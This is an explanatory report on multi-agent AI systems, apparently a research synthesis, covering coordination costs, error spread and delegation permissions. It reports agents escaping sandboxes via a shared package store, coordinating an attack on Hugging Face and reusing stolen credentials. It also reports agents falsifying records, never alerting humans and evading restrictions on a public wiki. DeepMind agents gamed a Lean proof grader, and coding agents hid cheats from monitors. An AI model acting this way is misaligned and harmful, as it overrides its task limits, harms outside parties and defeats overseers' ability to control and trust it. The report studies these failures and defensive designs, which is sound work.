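Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. In the two task sets they added later, this threshold matched the results for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set. The evidence for it is weaker than this suggests, because the 260 results come from only six task sets. When the researchers account for similarity between results from the same task set, the effect behind the threshold is no longer statistically significant.

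Coordination itself becomes more expensive as groups grow. Kim and colleagues fit the number of turns, T, that a group of n agents takes with

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

For ten agents, this predicts about 157 turns, while a single agent took seven. Most of their groups had no more than four agents, but a separate test went up to nine. In that test, an older Google model did best with seven agents, while a stronger model stopped improving at a smaller group size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar number for building web applications, where token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, each agent used more tokens, and the total kept rising.

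Large swarms may still be useful. Kim and colleagues divided a fixed budget among the agents, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, while OpenAI's mathematical swarm used about 130 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that ten agents sharing one agent's budget will usually waste much of it on coordination, but the trade-off is different when each added agent gets its own budget.

### How errors spread

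Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for debating peers, 5.1 for the mixed arrangement and 4.4 with a central coordinator. They analysed tokens in the records of runs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, so the first figure doesn't mean that an independent group gives 17 times as many wrong answers.

A simpler measure divides the group's failure rate by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give 1.18 for independent groups (63.0% failures against 53.4%) and 1.01 for groups with a coordinator. Independent agents send each other no messages, so their errors cannot spread, but the group also has no one to catch them. A coordinator did catch some errors. Agents left out a fact they needed at a rate of 8.3% with a coordinator and 24.1% in independent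 groups. In the statistical model of overall success, the amplification figure had no significant effect of its own.

A coordinator therefore seems to help against workers' errors, but it also becomes a weak point. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted errors in groups where every worker communicates through one manager. In LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, an error planted at the manager made the whole system fail every time. An error planted at a worker spread only if the manager accepted it.

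The same weakness appears when messages are lost. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), when one kind of message failed to arrive, chains and hierarchies failed in about 97% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Flat groups failed in only 37% to 62% of such runs, because they had a second, direct route for the same evidence. The flat groups' advantage almost disappeared when the fault came before the evidence had reached the second route.

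*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) puts these results into one model. It measures how an agent responds to faulty information, then combines the responses along the links between agents to predict the effect on the whole system. The prediction depends on the pattern of links, but also on where the error enters and whose output counts as the final answer. That explains how a coordinator can reduce errors in one experiment and spread them in another.

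In a tree of agents that create agents, every parent coordinates its own branch. In the tree of 156 agents from the first section, where each parent has five children, a wrong instruction from the root can reach 155 agents, and one from a child of the root can reach 30. An agent on the last level has no agents below it, so its error spreads only if its parent accepts the result.

Errors can also travel far before anyone notices them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors in 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between an error's origin and its first symptom. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. Ninety percent of the runs of one system, Magentic-One, contained evidence against the error that no agent used. Because the study covered only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents stop errors.

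Evidence goes unused partly because groups tend to settle on what most members already believe. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as candidates for a job. Facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the better one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time over 400 trials. Groups running the other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, even though a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. A human supervisor who corrects one agent may therefore be relying on that agent to convince the others.

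More trust between agents would not be a complete remedy, because agents that believe a lone dissenter too easily will also believe one who lies. In a separate test, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

### Do groups behave less ethically than one agent?

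The studies of error spread mostly count wrong answers. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a group breaks ethical rules that the same model follows when it works alone. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, built an AI consultancy and an AI software team. The consultancy wrote proposals for ten business problems based on real American enforcement cases. The software team built a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation, and a treatment policy for sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) that could save money by missing patients.

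With Opus 4.1, groups scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. For the consultancy, a language model graded ethics from 1 to 7 using principles from the document that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from poorer customers who often refinanced or paid late fees. A single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer products, scoring 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A group proposed finding such customers by postcode and preparing documents to defend the practice, scoring 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

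Refusals explain only part of the difference. The average gap in ethics was 2.92 points, and 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed every refusal. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had produced them also found the groups' work less ethical, at 0.38 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the effect isn't just a product of the automatic grader. The grader may exaggerate it, though, because its scores showed a larger gap, 0.42 against 0.85.

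The records of the runs suggest two causes. When a manager divided a task, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. Agents with broader roles did object, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers did little better. In one software run, an agent that had written a balanced way of ranking news approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation without pointing out the conflict.

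Going from one agent to several mattered more than adding further agents. In the software tasks with Opus 4.1, a single agent scored about 0.95 for ethics, while teams of two, four and eight scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85. Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents with different roles and connections. Each consultancy's structure was enforced by limiting which agents could email each other, not just described in a prompt. Hierarchies did slightly worse on both business and ethics, but no structure removed the problem.

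A better model, Opus 4.5, removed most of the ethics gap between single agents and groups in two of the three settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task, single agents and groups improved by the same amount, so the gap remained at 0.142. OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap, but this is weak reassurance because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Groups can behave worse than their members, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the task. A company would need to test its own group to know whether it has the problem.

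### Groups that agents create themselves

In most of these experiments, researchers set the number of agents, their roles, and which agents could contact each other. Agents that create agents make some of these decisions themselves. The results on conformity should still apply to them, since a parent agent often creates children that run the same model as it does. It is less clear whether results from teams of four or eight agents with fixed roles apply to a tree of agents whose shape nobody chose.

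*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tests a single step of such a tree. A principal agent receives a task and can refuse it, pass it on unchanged, or rewrite it for a subordinate, perhaps leaving out sensitive context. The subordinate sees only the instruction, not the original task or the principal's reasoning, so it might carry out an instruction it would have refused had it known the purpose. Narrow roles caused trouble in the same way in Shen and colleagues' consultancy.

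Gandhi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whole trees of agents. On their web research questions, agents could delegate up to four levels below the root. The trees reached 2.9 levels on average when a single agent could also solve the question. They reached the maximum of four on the hardest questions, which only the recursive agent could solve, so the experiment cannot show where the model would have stopped by itself. The trees also left far more to check, because the recursive agent took 121 steps on questions that both systems solved, while the single agent took five.

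Other designs limit depth more tightly. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), each sub-agent gets the same tools and the same ability to spawn as its parent, with a default depth limit of three. *AgentSpawn* (2026), a system for long programming tasks, proposes three levels, including the first agent, and a limit of 30 minutes for each child. The system used 134,000 tokens per task on average, 54% more than a single agent. With ten children per agent, its depth limit would allow 111 agents, while three levels below the first agent would allow 1,111. Both works justify their limits by coordination overhead or the danger of unlimited growth. These are good reasons for a limit, but they don't show that people can supervise a tree of that size.

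### Can an overseer still steer the group?

Researchers have least often measured whether agents in a running group follow a correction. Kim et al. and Gandhi et al. measured success, cost and how agents divide work. Shen et al. graded finished products, and Anthropic mostly watched what agents did after it started them. None of these four studies reports sending a correction to a running group and counting how many agents followed it.

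Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who face too much agent activity tire and begin to trust the system too readily. In the game experiment, 80 Opus 4.6 agents opened 980 pull requests in 12 hours. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need 163 hours to review them all. A second model could help, but the reviewers in Shen and colleagues' work were deferential, which suggests that adding a reviewer doesn't guarantee a real check.

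Checking each agent separately can also miss problems in the group. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring individual agents failed when an attacker split a harmful task among them. He also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents may not be corrigible (ready to let its operators correct it or shut it down) even when each agent in it is. According to Anderson, the system cards that developers publish with new models contain almost no tests of groups. In the card for Anthropic's Opus 5, he found only Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of group capabilities.

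Researchers could add a direct test of steering to experiments like Anthropic's without much difficulty. They could start groups of 10, 40 and 160 agents on the same task and have a person change one requirement or withdraw one permission halfway through. They would then record how many agents complied, how long they took, and how much work continued under the old instructions. Repeating the test with agents that can create others would show whether the change also reaches agents the person didn't know existed.

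## What has happened when agents organised themselves?

Two groups of agents have formed structures that nobody designed. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, divided up work and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents that were free to talk drew wide attention because some of the agents had begun to cheat and others had tried to stop them.

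### How the agents found each other

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers that should have cut them off from the internet and from each other. But they all installed software from the same internal package store.

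OpenAI later allowed three outsiders to investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the events from the agents' messages and transcripts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. Late on the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for ideas in the package store, where it had noticed traces of other agents. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

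Within hours, agents on this message board knew how to work out the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper about ExploitGym and expected a grader to check how each agent had obtained its flag. Most of the activity on the board over the next day and a half went into trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

The attack on Hugging Face's servers grew out of this effort. Its aim was to find records that would show how the grader worked. When one agent found a way in on 11 July and another confirmed it on the board, hundreds stopped other work to join. About 700 took part in total, and by that afternoon roughly 60% of the board's traffic concerned the attack.

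### How one agent came to direct others

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes. The newcomer, which Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big], wrote in its reasoning that it should build a way to delegate instead of owning everything, and began to hand out work.

PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the share among all agents on the board could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

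PHASEONE[big] had no permissions that the other agents lacked. In Anthropic's game experiment, a prompt named one agent chief executive, but PHASEONE[big] gained a similar position because it had notes and a large budget, and because other agents did what it asked. An investigator can follow an ordinary delegation chain back to a person, but these chains led back to an agent that no person had put in charge.

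Some agents accepted requests that put their own tasks at risk. PHASEONE[big] told several long-running agents to find others with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. One recruit agreed and then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, saying the result could "save hundreds", and the recruit appears to have gone ahead.

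The agents also developed rules for shared work. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and "owner" to show that a resource was in use or that a plan should stop. One agent wanted to replace a file whose owner had stopped answering. It announced a countdown, heard no objection and went ahead, and the owner later thanked it. Another proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. After some agents posted under other agents' names, at least 19 began publishing cryptographic keys so that others could verify who had written a message. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

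Leadership changed with the task. The main coordinators of the attack were agents other than PHASEONE[big], including the one that had gained the deepest access. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the chief coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. The attack then faded. This is weak evidence that a swarm collapses without its leaders, because many ordinary members had stopped too and the attack had found nothing useful about the grader.

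### Why agents joined an attack they considered out of scope

While the attack was growing, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them joined in. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons written down by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 mentioned a direct assignment, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The categories overlap, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully, but a shared aim seems to have drawn in far more agents than orders did.

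Many of the agents recognised that attacking another company was outside their task. One noted this but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part and another that avoided the most destructive steps but kept using stolen credentials.

The board's own rules occasionally restrained an agent. One agent that had gained access to an email account asked the others whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first obeyed, though both remained part of the attack.

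No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and another that there was no user to tell. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the responsible authority.

### How far the incident generalises

The incident shows that a population of agents can become organised in a way its developer didn't choose. It doesn't show a population growing out of control by spawning, because OpenAI launched all of these agents and chose how many there were.

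The agents that encountered the attack were a selected group, so the participation rate for an average agent could be much lower than the 90% or more seen here. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

The conditions were also unusual. About 95% of the agents on the board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. An estimated 30% to 40% of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93%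 of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents would have had less reason to look for help if they could have declared a task broken and stopped.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of the material. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Agents had also falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small test.

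OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication. Wijk and colleagues say that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, except where they marked it. They also say that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting. The counts of agents and messages come from a nearly complete copy of the board and are more certain than the explanations of why agents acted as they did.

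### Did training as sub-agents cause it?

OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began because models generalised from their multi-agent training: they had learned to collaborate when they had the tools for it, and then looked for ways to collaborate when they didn't. According to OpenAI, the main model in the incident was trained for both persistence and collaboration, and severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to it.

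The explanation also fits how agents on the board took orders. A sub-agent learns that a message from another agent can be a legitimate instruction. An assignment from PHASEONE[big] looked much like a legitimate instruction, and the agents had no reliable way to tell an authorised orchestrator from a self-appointed one. OpenAI reports that agents didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents.

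But a rise during one training run could be explained equally well if agents that shared answers scored higher, since training would then have reinforced sharing whether or not the model had ever been a sub-agent. Anderson considers sub-agent training the less worrying cause because developers could change how they teach deference, while a general tendency to coordinate whenever it helps might come back in any sufficiently demanding training. Training two models that differ only in their multi-agent tasks would help distinguish between the two explanations.

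Another developer's model has shown a milder form of the behaviour. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. This makes a cause specific to OpenAI less likely. Sub-agent training could still be a cause, because Anthropic probably does something similar.

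### Groups that formed again

The July board wasn't the first. OpenAI traces the earliest message in its package store to 12 May, when an agent in training asked whether anyone had found a missing file. A team at the company saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know what it meant. They rebuilt the package store after an outage and unintentionally erased the board. Agents had a new one by 8 July.

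Agents also used at least one public website. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages that agents posted over six weeks, under 3,700 self-chosen names, on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers. The number of agents may be different, since an agent can change its name. The agents apparently had a research task that allowed them to read the internet but not write to it, and they used the site to trade answers and ways around their restrictions. Outside researchers found the messages in late August, and Reuters made the case public. OpenAI said the case was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) then reported that agents had reached twelve more websites.

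In one case, agents continued what earlier agents had started, without any contact between them. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found credentials that the earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package store and used them to regain administrator access. The next day, staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. On 29 July, it identified and shut down one more version.

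### A hundred agents and 71 conjectures

In DeepMind's study, researchers gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. Some of the conjectures were easy and some were unsolved. The agents were allowed to cooperate, and they had a public message board, private messages and a shared library to which the system automatically added every accepted proof. The researchers instructed the agents not to cheat and warned that any agent that tried to bypass the check would get "zero credit".

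Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describe the run in detail. After 57 minutes, the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found that it could redefine the symbols in a problem to make an unproved conjecture trivially true, and the grader accepted the result. The system published this "proof" in the library. Other agents studied it, copied the method and later passed it on in messages. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

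| Group | Number of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5 | Refused or hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused, and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on honest proofs until no problems remained |

Only 38 agents noticed the cheating and so had a choice to make. Of these, 24 objected and 14 cheated, though the groups overlap slightly because some of the agents that cheated also reported the flaw.

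The rules of the competition pushed some honest agents towards cheating. The first accepted answer to a problem closed it for good, so an agent could spend an hour on an honest proof and lose to another agent that used a trick taking a minute. Agents also saw false proofs enter the library without penalty. One concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

The objectors audited the library, posted public warnings, filed bug reports and proposed repairs to the grader. One announced that it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored integrity. Another confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, reported it and quit.

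None of this stopped the cheating. The complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read until the run was over, and the agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author. According to The Next Web, the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes it less likely that one odd agent was the cause.

### Should operators isolate agents or give them channels?

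After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and much more automated monitoring of its models' reasoning. The case for isolation is that agents with separate tasks don't need to communicate, and preventing them from doing so stops them from recruiting each other.

The DeepMind researchers argue that agents will improvise channels if they have none, and that operators should therefore offer good ones that people and other agents can read. They draw on Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures without ruining them. Applied to agents, her findings suggest penalties that start small and increase with repeated offences, a procedure for settling disputes, and a role for the agents in making the rules.

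The isolation that failed at OpenAI was incomplete, because the agents shared a package store. Giving each agent a separate, read-only copy would have closed that route. Closing it would have mattered, because Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over long runs. Full isolation is difficult because every shared service is a possible channel, and the operator has to find them all before the agents do.

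An official message board might have attracted some of the early traffic at OpenAI. The first message on the main board was only a request for ideas about an impossible task, and a person who read it could have withdrawn the task. But an official board helps only if somebody reads the messages and acts on them. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours to read 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's staff had also seen an improvised board in May without recognising its importance.

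Rules the agents made themselves would have helped even less. The agents at OpenAI already had owners, vetoes and holds, and they used them mainly to run the attack more smoothly. The agents on the board would have easily voted for the attack. DeepMind's agents might have voted the other way, 24 to 14, if the vote had been limited to those that understood the problem. Collective rule-making serves the operator when most of the agents involved already share the operator's goals.

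In DeepMind's case, cutting off communication would have defeated the purpose, because the researchers wanted to see agents collaborate. According to The Next Web, they also thought it would not have prevented the cheating and would have removed the audit. The first claim is partly right, because Prover-theta found the flaw without help and could have kept using it alone. But without the library, the method would have reached other agents more slowly, if at all. The organisers could also have audited the accepted proofs themselves without first showing them to 100 agents.

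*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides experimental evidence for both sides. Vaid gave over 20,000 agents programming problems with one faulty test, which an agent could pass only by breaking the rules. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Once agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These results support keeping agents apart.

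Honest messages also had a large effect. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. In networks of 256 agents, three rounds after cheating first spread, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest agents had stayed silent and 12% if they had posted warnings. This supports the view that agents can use a channel to spread resistance as well as bad ideas. But timing matters, because 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the system had already accepted the cheat.

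Mild penalties did less. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents that saw them in the team's record went on to cheat. A note saying that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Other agents can still see how a cheat works after it is marked as rejected, so it would be safer to hide unchecked work from them. DeepMind's library instead published each proof as soon as a faulty grader had passed it. An hour's delay before publication would have outlasted the whole episode, but it would also have slowed honest collaboration.

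Most of these figures come from one small OpenAI model, and the effect varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. The honest agents also had no way to pass, which is true of ExploitGym's impossible tasks but not of most work.

Monitoring a channel depends on agents saying what they are doing. OpenAI's agents mostly did, and the investigators found very little effort to hide from people. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), however, found that coding agents submitted cheats and either left them out of their written reasoning or presented them as legitimate. Vaid also cites earlier work in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked honest to a monitor, and the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. If operators use the messages on a channel to penalise agents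 during training, those messages may become less informative.

The evidence favours isolating agents that have unrelated tasks and giving them a way to report a broken task to a person. For agents that have to cooperate, it favours readable channels and someone who can act on a complaint within minutes. Neither group had graduated sanctions, so these cases don't test them. It isn't obvious how well such sanctions would work on an agent that will stop existing in an hour and has no reputation to protect.

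### Do swarms tend towards more ambitious goals?

Anderson argues that swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, which will make them more dangerous. He regards the Hugging Face incident as mixed evidence.

He first argues that swarms form when agents recruit others, and that an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to do this because it needs more resources than it has. OpenAI's agents did look for help mainly when they were stuck, but although the task was hard, their goal was only to pass a test. The incident supports the claim that difficulty leads agents to seek each other out. The further claim, that in more capable models the stuck agents will be those with the most ambitious goals, is still a prediction.

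Anderson also suggests, more tentatively, that goals drift within a swarm, because an agent that acquires an ambitious goal will try harder to spread it. The agents at OpenAI did expand their methods, from asking for ideas to breaking into another company. Of the 100 agents whose reasons the investigators classified, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be useful to the group. But their goal stayed much the same. PHASEONE[big] appeared to lose interest in the attack when it found no connection to the test, and Anderson acknowledges that the swarm kept to an unambitious goal.

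Other evidence suggests that drift does not happen easily. Anderson cites a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues of how misaligned ideas spread between agents, and it found that the risks are currently easy to reduce. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Whether agents keep cheating seems to depend heavily on what is in their context.

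The last part of Anderson's argument is about selection. If operators keep shutting swarms down, the most persistent and best hidden will survive, and he expects those to be more ambitious too. His example is the board that came back after OpenAI erased it. But selection requires something to survive and pass on its traits, and the agent that founded the new board did not even know about another board that agents had started five hours earlier. It came up with the idea independently. This suggests that the tendency came from the model and its situation, so any new batch of the same agents might have done the same.

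Later agents did inherit some things. Those that rediscovered the board after 13 July adopted the first group's signed messages, and the agents of 19 July used credentials that others had left behind. Training is another route, because some of OpenAI's models encountered improvised boards while being trained, and accounts of the incident will probably enter the training data of future models. Anderson doesn't expect one incident to have a large effect, but thinks repeated ones could strengthen the tendency from one generation of models to the next.

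## How should authority be given to a new agent and taken back?

When OpenAI's agents regained administrator access on 19 July 2026, they used credentials that earlier agents had obtained and that still worked after those agents had ended. The same can happen with any sub-agent, so the software that starts one has to set what it may do, for how long, and who can stop it.

Suppose a company's agent compares suppliers' invoices with their contracts, and can read and write files in the folders that hold them. It starts a child agent to list last month's invoices, and the child starts a grandchild to read the scanned ones.

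### Giving a child less authority than its parent

The parent's permissions form a set:

P = {read invoices, write invoices, read contracts, write contracts}

The child only needs C = {read invoices}. Attenuation requires each agent's set to lie within its parent's, so C ⊆ P and G ⊆ C, where G is the grandchild's set. If the child requests {read invoices, write invoices} for the grandchild, the harness keeps only what the request has in common with C, and the grandchild gets {read invoices}. The same rule can cover amounts and times:

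| Agent | Permissions | File reads | Expires | Further levels it may start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Read and write both folders | 1,000 | 17:00 | 2 |
| Child | Read invoices | 200 | 15:00 | 1 |
| Grandchild | Read invoices | 50 | 14:30 | 0 |

Giving every new agent a copy of the parent's login would be easier but riskier. A grandchild that followed instructions hidden in a scanned invoice could then rewrite the contracts. The company also couldn't block the grandchild without blocking the parent.

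Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, turn attenuation into an exact rule. In their system, an agent needs a token, a signed digital permit, for each kind of action on each resource. The parent in the example would have four and could pass one on. A child's token is valid only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

where a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of further hand-overs allowed. The marked letters belong to the child. Because d is a whole number that falls at every step, no chain can go on forever.

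The rule doesn't compare a parent's children with each other, so b has the same weakness as other per-agent limits. Ten children could each get the parent's full number of reads, so limiting the total still requires a shared account.

Attenuation, the narrowing of authority at each step, is popular, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes it as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a settled consensus.

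### How a token can carry the chain

A service that receives a request from the grandchild probably has no record of it, so the token must show where the grandchild's authority came from. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), each token lists the giver, the receiver, the permitted actions and an expiry time. It also contains a hash of the previous token, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters that token. The first giver in the chain must be a human.

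With AgentCap's rules, the invoice chain would work like this:

1. The company's policy software signs a token that lets the parent read invoices.
2. The parent writes a token for the child with fewer reads and an earlier expiry, and signs it.
3. The child does the same for the grandchild.
4. When the grandchild opens an invoice, a gateway in front of the folder follows the chain back to the company's token. It checks every signature, confirms that no step widened the authority, and makes sure that nobody has revoked any of the tokens.

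If the grandchild changes "read" to "write" in its token, the signature no longer matches. If another agent steals the token, the gateway rejects it because the token names the agent that may use it.

Designers disagree about how to express the narrowing of authority. *InterSAGE* (2026) contrasts two methods. One puts small logical rules in the token, and the gateway evaluates them at every step. The other, which InterSAGE uses, computes each narrowing as the overlap between two sets. Rules can express finer conditions, such as allowing only invoices under 10,000 dollars, but every gateway has to run the software that interprets them.

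Even a valid chain proves only that the grandchild may read invoices, not that reading this particular invoice helps with what the user asked for. Each agent summarises the task for the next, and details get lost. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this the transitive delegation problem.

### Why ordinary OAuth fits badly

Most online services already let people delegate access through OAuth, the standard behind requests such as "allow this app to see your calendar". The user approves a list of permissions, called scopes, and a server issues a token to the app.

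*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, finds existing OAuth suitable when an agent works within a single organisation while the user waits for the result. South considers OAuth weaker when agents work across organisations or long after the user has left, and he lists agents that create sub-agents as an open problem.

An extension called token exchange can record that one agent acts for another, which acts for a user. But *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording this chain doesn't narrow the authority passed along it. A developer can request a smaller scope for each child, but the standard doesn't calculate the reduction or require it. A token's contents also stay fixed after the server issues it, while a parent may discover what its child needs only during the task.

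A company can still build attenuation on top of OAuth, but it has to supply the narrowing rule itself and, in a tree of 1,111 agents, exchange up to 1,110 tokens.

### The confused deputy

Attenuation limits what the grandchild can do with its own tools, but the grandchild's text still reaches agents with more authority, because the grandchild reports to the child, which reports to the parent. If the grandchild's report includes "the contracts folder is out of date and should be replaced", the parent may replace the folder.

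The computer scientist Norm Hardy named this problem in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates other programs, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging information. One customer chose the system's billing file, which was in the same folder. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

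The compiler had authority from two sources and could not specify which one it was using. It wrote statistics for the system and debugging information for the customer, but the computer checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file. Hardy's solution was to require the customer to supply a permission along with the file's name. The customer had no permission for the billing file, so the request would have failed. Such transferable permissions are called capabilities, and AgentCap's tokens are a modern version of them.

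Language models are easy to misuse as deputies because, as Reid and colleagues note, developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. Reid and colleagues also describe a variant of this misuse in which an agent that lacks a permission creates another agent that has it, and tells the new agent to do the job.

Suppose the invoice agent cannot send email, but the harness offers a "correspondence" template that includes permission to send it. If the harness gives each new agent every permission in its template, the invoice agent can send email through a child created from that template. Attenuation prevents this by giving the child only the permissions that both its template and its parent have.

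Under strict attenuation, an agent can pass on only permissions it has. An orchestrator that needs a database specialist and an email specialist must therefore have database and email access itself, even if it never uses either. This makes the orchestrator the most valuable agent to attack. A company can reduce this risk by separating the right to use a permission from the right to pass it on. The orchestrator could then start an email specialist for an approved purpose without being able to send email itself. But it could also misuse the right to pass on permissions, so software outside the agent has to check the purpose and recipient of each grant.

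### Checking every privileged action

Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority every time an agent takes an action that needs special permission, not only at the start of a task, because permissions may change while the agent waits, retries or hands over work. If the company closes the invoices folder at 14:20, an agent that received access at 14:00 should be refused the next time it tries to read the folder.

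AgentCap goes further and issues authority for individual actions. In its banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. Before issuing it, the software checks seven conditions, including whether the stated purpose is on an approved list. It also checks where the recipient's name came from. A name supplied by the user is acceptable, but the payment fails if the name appears only in a document that an outsider could have written. This check addresses the confused deputy problem directly because it tests whose wishes the payment reflects.

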